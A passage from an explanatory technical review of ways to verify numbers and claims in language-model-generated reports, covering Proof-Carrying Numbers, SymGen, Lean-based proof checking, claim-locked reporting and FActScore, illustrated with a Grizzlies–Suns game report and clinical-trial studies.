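A *policy* sets how closely the displayed number *v*, converted to the claim's unit, must match *v*₀. It can allow one or more of four kinds of match:

- *Exact*: *v* = *v*₀.
- *Rounded*: round(*v*, *d*) = round(*v*₀, *d*), where *d* is the number of decimal places.
- *Alias*: *v* × *s* = *v*₀ for some factor *s* in an approved set, such as 1,000 for "thousand".
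- *Tolerance*: |*v* − *v*₀| ≤ max(δ, ρ|*v*₀|), and the tagged number comes with a qualifier such as "about". The margin is a fixed amount δ or a proportion ρ of the value, whichever is larger.

With δ = 0.5 and ρ = 5%, the margin for 5.7 is max(0.5, 0.285) = 0.5. "About 6%" would pass, but "6%" without the qualifier would not. Solatorio suggests exact matching for drug doses, rounding to one decimal place for growth rates, and a tolerance for journalism. The data provider can publish a policy with the data, so that each developer doesn't have to invent one.

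Every number gets one of three labels. It is *verified* if its tag leads to a claim and the values match, *flagged* if it has a tag but fails the check, and *bare* if it has no tag. The interface shows a check mark beside verified numbers, a warning beside flagged ones, and nothing beside bare ones.

### What the theorems guarantee

The notation *R*(*t*, *c*; Π) = 1 means that the tagged number *t* matches the claim *c* under the policy Π. Solatorio's *soundness* theorem states that for every number *t* labelled verified, the retrieved data contain a claim *c* with *R*(*t*, *c*; Π) = 1. The *fail-closed* theorem states that a number stays unverified if it has no tag, if its identifier doesn't exist or if the values don't match. Both theorems follow directly from the design, because the verifier labels a number verified only after a successful comparison.

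This is useful when a model answers without consulting the data. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an assistant that assesses new connections to an electricity grid. DeepSeek-R1 skipped the calculation tool and reported "approximately 127 MW" for a point on the grid where the verified limit was 3.9 MW. In a PCN system, the model would have had no claim matching the 127, so the system could not have given the number a check mark. It would still have displayed the number, though, and if the number was bare, the reader would have had to notice the missing mark.

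Another theorem is that the model can't obtain the verified label by writing a check mark or the word "verified". The theorem doesn't cover what the reader sees, so if the model typed a check mark after an untagged number, the interface would need to remove it or make its own marks look different.

### True sentences that fail and false ones that pass

The soundness theorem is only as strong as the relation *R*, and *R* compares values. The table applies the formulas to five cases, the first reported by Solatorio and the other four constructed.

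| Text | Value in the claim | Policy | Label | Is the text true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Philippines grew by 5.69% | 5.69201612823412 | Exact | Flagged | Yes, after rounding |
| Indonesia grew by 5.7% | 5.7, for the Philippines | Exact | Verified | No |
| The economy grew by 5.6% | 6.4 | Rounded to a whole number | Verified | No |
| The factory employs 5 people | 5,000 | Alias, with 1,000 approved | Verified | No |
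| Memphis scored 56 after half-time | No claim | Any | Bare | Yes |

The sentence about Indonesia is the most serious case. Its tag contains the identifier of the Philippine figure, so the verifier compares 5.7 with 5.7 and gives the sentence a check mark. Indonesia's economy grew by 5.03% that year, according to the Inquirer's *Indonesia's economy tops forecast but worries remain* (2025). The claim names its country, but none of the four formulas uses the country, year or indicator, so "Philippine inflation was 5.7% in 2024" would also pass.

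Solatorio writes in the World Bank blog post *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* that PCN ensures no number appears official unless it matches the authoritative dataset. The Indonesian sentence meets this condition because its 5.7 matches a figure in the dataset, but the sentence is still false.

A reader could find the mistake by moving the cursor over the number, because *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* can display the claim's details there. But similar labels in SymGen did not help people find more errors, and a check mark gives readers even less reason to look. A safer interface would print "Philippines, 2024" next to the mark. This would take little extra work, because the World Bank's PCN code library already handles the area and period along with each value. A program could also search the sentence for the country's name, but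 that would fail for "its economy grew by 5.7%", which doesn't name the country.

The rounding error has a simpler cause. In Solatorio's example, a model writes 6 when the value is 5.7, which is ordinary rounding. But the formula rounds both numbers, so it would also accept 5.6 when the correct value is 6.4, because both round to 6. The displayed number can therefore be wrong by almost a whole percentage point. Jo and colleagues' definition avoids this by requiring the number in the text to equal a rounding of the correct value. If the correct value is 6.4, it would accept 6 or 6.4 and reject 5.6.

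Solatorio proves that relaxing a policy never removes a check mark. This is true when a developer adds a new kind of match to those already allowed, but it can fail when both numbers are rounded and the developer replaces one-decimal rounding with whole-number rounding. For example, 5.46 and 5.52 match at one decimal place because both round to 5.5, but they round to 5 and 6 as whole numbers.

The alias formula accepts a displayed 5 for 5,000 whether or not the word "thousand" follows. An implementation could easily require the word, just as the tolerance formula requires a qualifier.

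Strict policies produce false alarms instead. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database returned the growth rate with 14 decimal places. The model wrote 5.69%, and the verifier flagged it because the policy required an exact match. Few people would write the number any other way, and a reader who sees many such warnings will learn to ignore them. The model also wrote that growth "is projected to be" 5.69%, although nothing in the retrieved record marks the figure as a projection. If the model had copied all 14 decimal places, the verifier would have given the number a check mark, and the unsupported word "projected" would have remained in the text.

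PCN has no claim for Memphis's 56 points because it handles only values that the retriever supplies. Solatorio leaves ratios, totals and other computed values to future work. SymGen can already compute the 56 from two fields.

### No measurements yet

Solatorio reports no measurements, saying only that models in early experiments tagged numbers with "reasonable recall". The project's documentation, the World Bank's *The problem PCN addresses*, recommends PCN for financial reports, medical statistics and legal texts, but also gives no test results. It is therefore unknown what share of numbers models tag, how often they choose the right identifier, and whether readers understand what an unmarked number means.

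SymGen's accurate references suggest that models can link numbers to the right data when field names are descriptive. But an identifier such as "0328", from Solatorio's demonstration, doesn't describe the data it refers to. An identifier such as "philippines_gdp_growth_2024" would probably reduce errors like the Indonesian one, and would make them easier for a person to spot.

Solatorio criticises SymGen because fabricated numbers can still look valid in its output. The criticism applies mainly to digits that the model types as plain text, and PCN doesn't prevent those either. PCN's main advantage is flexibility, since the model can write "about 6%" and still have the number checked.

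### Proving a formal version of the statement

To reject the Indonesian sentence, a checker has to test the whole statement. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes EG-VAR, a system that does this with the proof checker Lean. A language model translates the statement into Lean's formal language, retrieves values from the table with software tools, and writes a proof that the values support the statement. Lean then checks the proof. If the model can't find a valid proof within a set number of steps, the system abstains.

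A formal statement about Indonesia's growth would name Indonesia, so the Philippine value could not prove it. The system also handles sums, averages and rankings. However, someone must specify in advance, in Lean, what the cells mean, for example that a number in Conley's row and the "points" column is the number of points Conley scored. Ren has these rules prepared and audited once for each table, and they can then be reused for every question about that table.

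Ren tested the system on 120 numerical questions about tables, using formal statements prepared in advance. It answered all 120 correctly. The same model with the same tools but no proofs answered 114 correctly, and with only the table it answered 107. In a second test, the model also had to write the formal statements. Claude Sonnet got four of the 120 wrong (3.3%) and Claude Opus got two wrong (1.7%).

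Lean can't detect these mistakes, because it proves only the statement it receives. If the model translated a sentence about Indonesia into a formal statement about the Philippines, the proof would still succeed. The system greatly reduces the risk of a wrong calculation but still depends on a language model to translate the sentence correctly.

### Deciding what a report may claim

EG-VAR and PCN let the model choose what to write about. Fan and colleagues instead use software to decide which claims a report will contain before the model writes anything. They call this *claim-locked reporting* and tested it on reports about brain scans and clinical trials.

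Their main example comes from a study of 428 people, 248 with obesity and 180 of normal weight. The researchers measured how closely activity in each of 246 brain regions followed activity in every other region, which gives 246 × 245/2 = 30,135 pairs of regions, or *connections*. In the first analysis, 10,041 connections, about a third, differed significantly between the two groups.

The researchers had grouped people by body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. One group had a BMI of 30 or more, and the other had a BMI below 25. When the analysis also adjusted for BMI, only eight significant connections remained. In a second, public dataset, the number fell from 550 to zero.

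Group membership and BMI contain nearly the same information, so group membership explains little more once the analysis accounts for BMI. The results therefore don't support a separate effect of belonging to the obese group, but they also don't show that body weight is unrelated to the connections. Fan and colleagues present the case as a test of reporting, not as a finding about obesity.

A model could easily write "Obesity has an independent effect on 10,041 brain connections". The number is correct, so SymGen would render it and PCN would give it a check mark. The error is in "independent effect" and in leaving out the eight.

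Claim-locked reporting prevents this in five steps:

1. The *claim builder*, an ordinary program, reads the statistical results and creates a *claim ledger*, a list of everything the report may claim. Each entry contains the numbers and points to the results they came from. If a pointer leads nowhere, the builder doesn't create the entry. In this case, one entry covers both analyses, so the renderer will print the 10,041 together with the 8.
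2. The *risk auditor* compares each entry with a list of known problems in statistical reporting. It recognises that BMI defines the groups and attaches a warning, but it doesn't change the entry.
3. The *policy controller* turns warnings into restrictions. It can lower the permitted strength of a claim or exclude the claim altogether, but it can never raise the strength.
4. The *renderer* prints the numbers, tables, names and directions of effects from the ledger.
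5. The *writer*, a language model, adds short passages of connecting prose. Its instructions include the restrictions.

After the first three steps, the entry for the brain connections contains this information:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | The analyses before and after adjustment for BMI |
| Numbers | 10,041 connections before, 8 after, a fall of 99.9% |
| Direction | The group effect disappears after adjustment |
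| Warning | BMI defines the groups |
| Permitted strength | Cautious |
| Forbidden wording | "Independent obesity effect", "obesity-specific mechanism" |

The writing model doesn't determine the numbers or the direction, but it could fail to follow the instruction to avoid the forbidden wording.

### The same numbers in every report

Fan and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro write reports on the two groups of participants using seven methods. Each model ran each method five times per group, giving 20 reports per method. They measured the overlap between the numbers in reports from different runs as |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, where *A* and *B* are the sets of numbers in two reports. For example, if one report on the Phoenix game contains 102, 91 and 24, and another contains 102, 91 and 18, they share two of four different numbers, so the overlap is 50%.

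Claim-locked reporting had an overlap of 98.5%. The next highest, at 61.1%, was the *hybrid template*, in which the model chooses the values for fixed slots and software prints them. The table also includes results for 200 clinical trials, with 800 reports per method. "Strong sentences" contain a word such as "causal" or "conclusive" and no hedge such as "may".

| Method | Overlap, brain scans | Strong sentences per brain-scan report | Overlap, clinical trials |
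|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes freely | 32.3% | 2.95 | 74.7% |
| Prompt asks for faithfulness | 26.0% | 1.95 | 85.9% |
| Fixed output structure | 22.0% | 1.85 | 90.0% |
| Model must cite blocks of evidence | 24.1% | 1.50 | 73.2% |
| Model checks and revises its draft | 15.2% | 2.75 | 74.8% |
| Hybrid template | 61.1% | 2.25 | 79.5% |
| Claim-locked reporting | 98.5% | 0.75 | 100.0% |

The high overlap is expected because the same software prints the same ledger every time. Fan and colleagues therefore emphasise the gap of 37.4 percentage points over the hybrid template, which also prints its numbers with software. With only 20 reports per method, the 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from 15.1 to 59.7 points. Their measure is also lenient. It counts two numbers as equal if they differ by up to 5%, so 24 points and 25 points would match.

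Checking and revising a draft scored low because, as Fan and colleagues explain, the revision adds more numbers, and these vary from run to run. The low score doesn't mean that the check made the reports less accurate.

They also tested the parts of their method separately. When they used only the claim builder and the model wrote out the numbers, the overlap on brain scans was 85.0%. Adding the renderer raised it to 98.0%, and adding the risk auditor and policy controller raised it to 98.5%. Choosing the claims in advance accounted for about 24 of the 37 points gained over the hybrid template. The auditor and controller mainly affected the wording, reducing strong sentences from 1.40 to 0.75 per report.

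Four reviewers who didn't know which method had produced each text found a similar pattern in excerpts from the brain-scan reports. They counted an average of 0.60 cases of overly strong language per excerpt with claim-locked reporting, 1.85 with the hybrid template and 2.55 when the model wrote freely. For unsupported content, the averages were 0.53, 2.33 and 1.65. Even with claim-locked reporting, the model can add unsupported content to the connecting prose, because the ledger controls only what the software prints. The reviewers belonged to the research team, so independent readers might have judged differently.

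A stable report can still be wrong. If the original analysis used the wrong variables, or a program extracted a number incorrectly, the ledger would contain the error and every report would repeat it. Fan and colleagues accept this and treat reproducibility as necessary but not sufficient. Reproducibility matters here because a run that left out the adjusted analysis would change what readers conclude.

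Claim-locked reporting also needed the least computation of the four methods compared when DeepSeek wrote the brain-scan reports. It took 77 seconds per report, compared with 112 when the model wrote freely and 295 when it revised its draft. It used 39% fewer input tokens and 23% fewer output tokens than free writing. These figures leave out the time people need to write the rules.

### Increases reported as decreases

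The most important result of a clinical trial may be whether a treatment raised or lowered something. Fan and colleagues took their trials from a collection described in *Evidence Inference 2.0* (DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues, 2020). Doctors read articles about trials and recorded whether a treatment, compared with an alternative, had significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. They also marked the passage that supported their answer.

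One of Fan's team compared the direction in each report with the doctors' answer, without knowing which method had produced the report. Each method produced 120 reports, based on 30 trials. The last column leaves out reports with no clear direction.

| Method | Correct | Reversed | Unclear | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes freely | 103 | 14 | 3 | 12.0% |
| Prompt asks for faithfulness | 102 | 10 | 8 | 8.9% |
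| Fixed output structure | 103 | 13 | 4 | 11.2% |
| Model must cite blocks of evidence | 102 | 6 | 12 | 5.6% |
| Model checks and revises its draft | 98 | 11 | 11 | 10.1% |
| Hybrid template | 102 | 17 | 1 | 14.3% |
| Claim-locked reporting | 116 | 0 | 4 | 0.0% |

A second person checked 50 of the reports and agreed on 49. The differences between the first six methods are less certain than the number of reports suggests. Each trial appears four times per method, so three or four difficult trials could account for most of a method's reversals. The hybrid template's result still shows that having software print the numbers doesn't ensure that the words explaining them are correct. SymGen has this problem too, because both references in "rose from 5 to 3" can be correct even though "rose" is wrong.

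Claim-locked reporting reversed no directions, but it only had to pass on the doctors' answers from its ledger, so the test doesn't show whether the method can work out a direction from an article. DeYoung and colleagues had other doctors check the answers and estimated that 90–94% were correct, depending on who had given them. Fan and colleagues used only trials on which the doctors agreed, so their error rate is probably lower. But if 3% of the answers were wrong, claim-locked reporting would give the wrong direction for about 3% of trials, and the test would still show no reversals.

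Without doctors' answers, a program would have to determine the directions. DeYoung and colleagues' best model had an F1 of only 0.78 on this task, or 0.85 when it was given the right passage. Current models would probably do much better, but their mistakes would enter the ledger as facts. This is less of a problem for game reports and other data with a number for each side, because a program can subtract one number from the other.

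The test also excluded trials that found no significant difference. Such findings are easy to overstate, for example by writing that a treatment "tended to help". Fan and colleagues say the ledger would need a separate neutral category that forbids any wording suggesting the treatment worked.

### A faithfulness score that passes a reversed result

Fan and colleagues also scored the trial reports with FActScore, an automatic measure from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. It splits a text *y* into a set *A* of short statements that each contain one fact, then calculates the share that a source *C* supports:

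*f*(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) Σ 1[*a* is supported by *C*], summed over the statements *a* in *A*.

FActScore automatically estimates the share of a text's claims that a source supports. Min and colleagues developed it for biographies, which they compared with Wikipedia. Their error of less than 2% applies to the average scores of systems, not to scores for single texts.

On the 30 trials, claim-locked reporting had the lowest FActScore of the seven methods, at 0.552, although it was the only one that never reversed a direction. The others scored between 0.770 and 0.856. Two examples help explain why:

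- In one trial, a drug lowered the measured outcome. A report stated the opposite but reused numbers from the article, and it received a perfect score of 1.00. This is a *false pass*.
- In another trial, the outcome rose from 2.77 to 5.76. The claim-locked report gave this change correctly and received 0.00. This is a *false rejection*.

Fan and colleagues attribute both results to FActScore rewarding words that also appear in the source. The false rejection occurred because the report described the increase by giving the two numbers, and the source passage had no matching wording. In basketball, the equivalent false pass would be "Phoenix beat Memphis 102–91", where both numbers come from the record.

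Under the formula's definition, "the drug raised the outcome" is unsupported if the source reports a decrease, even if the two share many words, so a careful judge would reject it. The errors seem to come at least partly from how the language model applied the definition. Fan and colleagues called the judge only once per report, whereas Min and colleagues' program checks each fact separately. Claim-locked reports also contained many harmless numbers from outside the marked passage, which may have lowered their scores further. Two examples can't show how often such errors occur or whether a newer judge would avoid them.

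The study's automatic check on numbers was also misleading, because its counts favored the hybrid template over the more faithful claim-locked system. It flagged reports containing numbers that had no match in the evidence, including 181 claim-locked reports but only 89 from the hybrid template. Manual inspection of the flags found no invented statistical results in the claim-locked reports, compared with 20 in the hybrid template's reports (2.5% of 800) and 47 in those that the model wrote freely (5.9%).

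Claim-locked reporting scored highest, at 0.974, on SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated outputs with one another. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a system that always prints the same ledger will score well even if the ledger is wrong.

### Rules for every subject

Claim-locked reporting takes more preparation than writing a prompt. Someone has to define the types of claim, list the people or things that a report may name, and write the rules for finding and handling risks. This has to be done for each field, because rules about brain scans don't help with clinical trials. The brain-scan system also used a language model to help rate how well the scientific literature supports each type of claim. Fan and colleagues finalized these ratings before any report was written, but they recommend having experts check or replace them.

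A basketball version would need a rule for "led the team in scoring". The claim builder could compare the points of every player in the record and select Conley. The risk auditor should then detect that the small record lists only two Memphis players, and the policy controller could limit the claim to "Conley outscored Gasol". With the full statistics, the renderer could print "led the Grizzlies" itself, making the phrase as reliable as the number beside it.

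The developer would need similar rules for comebacks, winning streaks and every other kind of claim. P.J. Tucker's 11 rebounds would stay out of the report until someone wrote a rule about rebounds, just as with a hand-written template. The language model connects the claims more smoothly than a template does, but it also brings back some unsupported wording.

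## Statements that references and value checks cannot verify

A model using SymGen could write this about the Phoenix game:

```
Memphis dominated the first half, leading
{{ visitor.halftime }}-{{ home.halftime }}.
```

The rendered sentence "Memphis dominated the first half, leading 46-52" is false, because Memphis trailed by six points. But both references name the right fields and both numbers match the data, so a program comparing the values would accept them. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the words around accurate references can be wrong, and call the results "verifiable but incorrect generations".

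A query can catch this error by comparing 46 with 52. Checking other statements requires an agreed definition, data that the record lacks, or a person's judgement.

### The 84 errors that every automatic checker missed

All four automatic entries in the 2021 competition missed the same 84 of the 622 errors. Thomson and Reiter sorted these 84 by the kind of sentence that contained them.

| Kind of sentence | Errors | Example |
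|---|---|---|
| Simple statement | 27 | Buddy Hield had 29 points (they were Eric Gordon's) |
| Comparison of two teams | 26 | The Nets outscored the Kings 28–28 in the first quarter |
| "Only other" | 14 | Ben McLemore was the only other Net to reach double figures |
| Needs data from outside the game | 11 | A player's average over earlier games |
| Group of players | 6 | A wrong description of a duo |

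Word, context and not-checkable errors made up 45% of the 84 errors, compared with 30% of all 622 errors. Errors in ordinary numbers made up 8% of the 84, compared with 33% of the 622.

Surprisingly, 27 of the missed errors were in simple statements, which a program can check by looking up one player. The scoring may explain some of these misses. In the Hield sentence, the fewest-corrections rule counts the name as the error, so a checker that flagged only the 29 points would get no credit.

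Together, the four entries found 538 errors (86%), while the best single entry found 69%. Combining them would also combine their false alarms, and for three of the four, more than half of the flags were false alarms.

Thomson and Reiter warn that these harder errors could become a larger share of the total as systems stop making simple mistakes. Their data contain a hint of this. In the 60 training reports, the newest of the three systems made 5.5 number errors per report, while the older two made 7.9 and 10.4. But it made more context errors, with 1.7 per report compared with 0.6 and 0.3. The newer models that Sundararajan and colleagues studied fit the same pattern. Wrong or subjective words made up 39% of Llama's errors and 49% of Qwen's, compared with 28% in the training reports. This comparison is rough because the newer models worked from lists of plays instead of game statistics.

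### Correct numbers with the wrong relation or the wrong name

Words such as "led", "beat" and "rose" state a relation between values. Sundararajan and her co-authors found models writing that a team "tied the game" or "cut the deficit" when the list of plays showed no such change. A query can settle most of these claims if the data are detailed enough. Adding up the quarter scores on Land of Basketball shows that Memphis trailed 46–52 at half-time and led 76–71 after three quarters. This supports "Memphis took the lead in the third quarter" but not "Memphis took the lead for good in the third quarter", because the Suns could have briefly gone ahead again in the fourth. Checking that would require the list of plays.

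The model could also leave the choice of word to the renderer, since Jinja allows conditions:

```
{{ "leading" if visitor.halftime > home.halftime else "trailing" }}
```

For the Phoenix game, this prints "trailing". It would also print "trailing" for a 28–28 tie, so the condition needs a third case. A model can make mistakes when writing conditions, just as it can when writing formulas.

A correct value can also end up beside the wrong name. The Suns had two players called Morris. Markieff scored 20 points and Marcus scored four. The 20 in "Marcus Morris scored 20 points" could come from a valid reference to Markieff's points. If the name is also a reference, a program can test whether both fields belong to the same player. If the model typed the name, the program must first match it to a player in the record. "Morris" alone fits both players, and "he" doesn't identify a player, so a person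 or program must work out whom the sentence is about before a query can check it.

### The right sum for the wrong players

The small record lists two Memphis players, Conley with 24 points and Gasol with 18. A model could correctly calculate their average, (24 + 18)/2 = 21, and write "The Grizzlies' players averaged 21 points". But ten Grizzlies played, and their average was 10.2. Similarly, a model could write "The Grizzlies' top two scorers combined for 42 points", which is the right sum for Conley and Gasol. But Courtney Lee scored 22, so the top two combined for 46.

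Onderková and colleagues found a real example in text that a model generated from a table of one film's awards. The model wrote that the film, *Bird*, had won the most awards of any film at a festival, although the table had no information about the other films.

A query can settle such claims only if the data cover the whole group. Sometimes the record shows that they don't. The two listed players scored 42 of Memphis's 102 points. Unlisted players scored the other 60, so one of them could have scored more than Conley's 24. If only 20 points were missing, no unlisted player could have outscored him, and "Conley led the Grizzlies in scoring" would follow even from an incomplete list.

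Claims with "only other" also depend on the preceding text. Let *A* be the set of Grizzlies who scored at least ten points, and *M* the set of players the report has already mentioned. "The only other Grizzly in double figures was *x*" is true if

*A* \ *M* = {*x*},

meaning that *x* is the one member of *A* who is not in *M*. In the full statistics, *A* contains Conley, Lee, Gasol and Zach Randolph. If the report has already covered the first three, the sentence is true of Randolph. If an editor then cuts the passage about Lee, the sentence becomes false, although its own words and the data stay the same.

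A checker needs the full list of players and must track who the text has already mentioned. Suppose a sentence about Conley is followed by "The only other Grizzly in double figures was Marc Gasol". With only the small record, the checker would find no Grizzlies in double figures except Conley and Gasol, so it would wrongly accept the statement.

### Words without an agreed meaning

A local report on the game shows how hard it is to define "strong". Arizona Sports' *Poor second half dooms Phoenix Suns against Grizzlies* (2014) describes the Suns' six-point lead at half-time as a "strong start", their third quarter as "putrid" and their fourth as "mediocre". The Suns scored 19 points in the third quarter and 20 in the fourth, so a definition based on points scored would have to separate "putrid" from "mediocre" by one point. The margins explain the wording better, because the Suns lost the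 third quarter by 11 points and the fourth by six.

A program that required a ten-point margin for a "strong" half would reject this reporter's "strong start". An agreed definition makes it possible to check whether a text follows the house style, but readers may still use "strong" differently.

Definitions also have to cover ties. Zach Randolph and Jon Leuer both had six rebounds, more than any other Grizzly. "Randolph led the Grizzlies with six rebounds" is acceptable only if "led" allows a shared lead. "Led" was the most common wrong word in the 60 training reports, with 40 errors, although the annotators usually agreed that it was wrong. "Double-double" came second with 23, but basketball defines it exactly, so a program can confirm that Conley had one, with 24 points and 11 assists.

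Studies differ on whether to count subjective wording as an error. The prompt that Song and colleagues gave their judges lists "popular" as an example of a not-checkable error. *LLMs as Span Annotators* counts it as a mistake when a judge marks a subjective phrase such as "long-lasting usage" as a factual error, so the two studies could score the same annotation differently. Sundararajan and her co-authors count subjective phrases but don't treat them as factual errors. They report about 1.3 such phrases per summary for Llama and about 3.1 for Qwen, so the choice to count them as errors can noticeably change a system's error count.

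### True details that mislead

The words "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" are misleading only because they follow a sentence about the Grizzlies. Of the 51 context errors in the training reports, 50 involved players, and typically the text implied that a player was on the wrong team.

A program could catch the Thomas error by looking up each player's team and flagging any player mentioned right after an opponent unless the text also names the player's team. But this rule would also flag "Conley scored 24 points and Bledsoe 23", which would mislead few basketball fans even though Eric Bledsoe played for the Suns, Conley's opponents, so a person still has to judge what readers will conclude.

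Other context errors are easier to check. Sundararajan and her co-authors found descriptions of actions by players who hadn't taken part in the game or period. Land of Basketball's page lists Tayshaun Prince among the Grizzlies, so a search would find his name, but a query on playing time would show that he never left the bench, which contradicts any sentence about his contribution to the win.

### Causes, motives and predictions

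The sentence "Bledsoe's nine turnovers cost the Suns the game" contains a correct number, since Bledsoe did lose the ball nine times. But no field in the data shows whether the Suns would have won if he had lost it less often. More statistics might make the explanation more or less plausible without proving it.

The Suns' coach, Jeff Hornacek, blamed the loss on the third quarter, according to Arizona Sports. The score is consistent with his view, since the Suns lost that quarter by 11 points, which was also the final margin. But they were only five points behind when it ended and could still have won. If the data included his comment, they would support the sentence "Hornacek thought the Suns lost the game in the third quarter", but they wouldn't establish that he was right. Attributing a cause or motive to someone therefore gives a checker something to look up, as long as the data include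 what the person said.

A prediction such as "The Suns will win their next game" has no support in the record when the model writes it. The later result can show whether the prediction came true, but not whether there was good reason to make it. A schedule would be enough to check the date and opponent of the next game. In the training reports, wrong names increased sharply in the last sentence, which usually described the next game. The systems generated these details without a schedule. Thomson and Reiter argue that a system should avoid sentences for which it has no data.

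Benchmarks can reward statements that references and value checks cannot verify. Lin and Tang drafted model answers for their report-writing tasks with an automatic search that favoured causal reasoning and practical recommendations. People then checked that each key point followed from the tables. The reports under test are checked less thoroughly, because the vote between SQL queries covers only numerical claims and a language model alone judges whether other new claims are correct.

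A model can also label its own speculation. In *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (2026), three models described charts and labelled the basis of each claim. They marked 73.9% of their claims about real-world significance as speculative. An interface could show such labels to readers, but they are only the models' own classifications of where their claims came from. Even in claims labelled as coming directly from the chart, 22.5% of the 4,210 numbers did not match the available reference values. Some mismatches may have arisen because the data was filtered or averaged before it was charted.

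### Errors in the source data

As Adam Zewe notes in the MIT News article *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses*, the quality of the source data limits SymGen. For example, the Suns' arena was called the US Airways Center in November 2014, but ESPN's page for a more recent game, *Memphis Grizzlies @ Phoenix Suns*, lists the Mortgage Matchup Center. If a database stores only each team's current arena, a report on a game from November 2014 will contain the new name. The sentence naming the arena will be false, even though its reference is correct and it is faithful to the record. Catching the error requires a source that gives the arena's name on the day of the game.

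Labels can cause similar problems. Land of Basketball files the game under the 2015 season because the season ended that year. A model that writes "in" before a reference to the season field would date the game to 2015.

Some errors show up as inconsistencies within the data. If someone had typed 42 instead of 24 for Conley's points, the Memphis players' points would add up to 120 instead of 102. Conley's shooting figures would show that his total was the wrong number. He made nine shots from the field, three of them worth an extra point, and three free throws, so he scored 2 × 9 + 3 + 3 = 24 points. These tests would miss a basket credited to the wrong teammate, because both players' shots and points would still agree and the team total would stay the same. Only another source, such as a video of the game, could reveal that error.

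### What newer language-model checkers find

No one seems to have published a test of newer models on the 84 missed errors. The closest evidence comes from tests where models decide whether a table supports a claim. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) compares several ways to prompt models for this task. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on the more complex claims in TabFact, which uses Wikipedia tables, and on SciTab, which uses tables from computer science papers.

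| Method | TabFact | SciTab |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.1% | 52.9% |
| Reason step by step | 84.5% | 66.4% |
| Reason and run SQL queries | 86.4% | 61.5% |
| Write and run Python code | 85.9% | 58.0% |

TabFact has two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. SciTab adds a third, "not enough info". Reasoning greatly improved scores on both, which suggests that models can now check many claims that require several steps. Queries added little on TabFact and lowered the SciTab score by five points, although SciTab's 429 test claims are too few to be sure of that difference. SciTab's claims are often ambiguous, and a query can't resolve that. Automatically rewriting the prompts raised the best scores only to 86.9% on TabFact and 69.2% on SciTab. Larger and newer models would probably do better, but these averages don't show which kinds of claim they would still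 get wrong.

Models can also recognise values taken from the wrong part of a table. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether other models had misread tables or had made a different mistake, such as a calculation error. Three annotators reviewed 100 of its verdicts and found 92.67% correct on average. However, Claude had the right answers to the original questions, which a checker of a new report wouldn't have.

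Claims about a whole series are still hard to check if the data isn't presented clearly to the judge. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) had two open-weight models judge claims that a language model had generated from large tables. Both judges accepted 84% of the claims overall, but only 75% of those about constant change. In a sample of 100, the researchers found that the lower figure was usually due to how the data was presented. Llama 3.3 also rejected rounded numbers until they changed its prompt. These results suggest that a judge is likely to do worse on "only other" and similar claims when it receives only part of a table.

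The types of statement in a text also affect its error count. Onderková and colleagues found fewer errors on their newer tables, which they attribute partly to models making fewer claims about totals and extremes. A system can look more accurate just because it attempts fewer difficult statements.

There is much less evidence on misleading context, causes and motives. Song and colleagues defined a misleading fact for their judges only as one that is "misleading in the given context", and even the three researchers hardly agreed on which words fitted that definition. Without an agreed gold standard, it is hard to measure whether a newer judge finds these errors better.

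### Which checks would catch the twelve errors

The table shows the results of applying the checks to the flawed report on the Grizzlies–Suns game, using the small record. A value check compares a number in the text with the field it should match. A query can also compare fields with each other, and so could a careful language-model judge. Thomson and Reiter built the report to illustrate different errors, so the table doesn't show how common each kind of error is.

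| Error | Value check | Query on the small record | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2", Memphis's losses | Yes | Yes | – |
| "59", Memphis's first-half points | Yes | Yes | – |
| "42", Phoenix's first-half points | Yes | Yes | – |
| "out-scored", of Memphis in the first half | No | Yes | – |
| "leading", of Gasol | No | Yes | – |
| "strong", of Memphis's first half | No | Only with a definition | An agreed meaning of "strong" |
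| "Isaiah Thomas added" | No | Only to find his team | A judgement about what readers will infer |
| "Monday" | No | No | The date of the game |
| "Talking Stick Resort Arena" | No | No | The arena's name in November 2014 |
| "averaging 19 points on the season so far" | No | No | Thomas's points in the Suns' four earlier games |
| "on the road", of the next game | No | No | The Suns' schedule |
| "Boston Celtics", the next opponents | No | No | The Suns' schedule |

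## Measuring what the text leaves out

All twelve errors in the flawed report are in statements it makes, so a system could avoid them all by writing only "Mike Conley scored 24 points". This one-sentence report would have a supported share of 1/1, but readers wouldn't learn who won.

### Combining supported share and coverage

Coverage lowers the score of a report that says too little. The list of relevant facts used earlier has seven items: the final score, the half-time score, both teams' season records and the points of three players. Compare two reports against it:

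- **Report A:** "Mike Conley scored 24 points."
- **Report B:** "The Grizzlies (5–0) beat the Suns 102–91 after trailing 52–46 at half-time. Mike Conley scored 24 points and Marc Gasol 19."

One of Report B's five statements is false, because Gasol scored 18. The usual way to combine the supported share *s* and the coverage *c* is their harmonic mean, F1 = 2*sc* / (*s* + *c*).

| | Supported share | Coverage | F1 |
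|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Report B | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | 0.67 |

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores. An ordinary average would give Report A 0.57, which is high for a report that states only one fact.

F1 doesn't match an editor's priorities, though. Deleting the false statement about Gasol would raise Report B's F1 to 0.73, while leaving it in and adding Isaiah Thomas's 15 points would raise it more, to 0.77. F1 can help a developer compare systems, but an editor deciding whether to publish should look at the errors separately.

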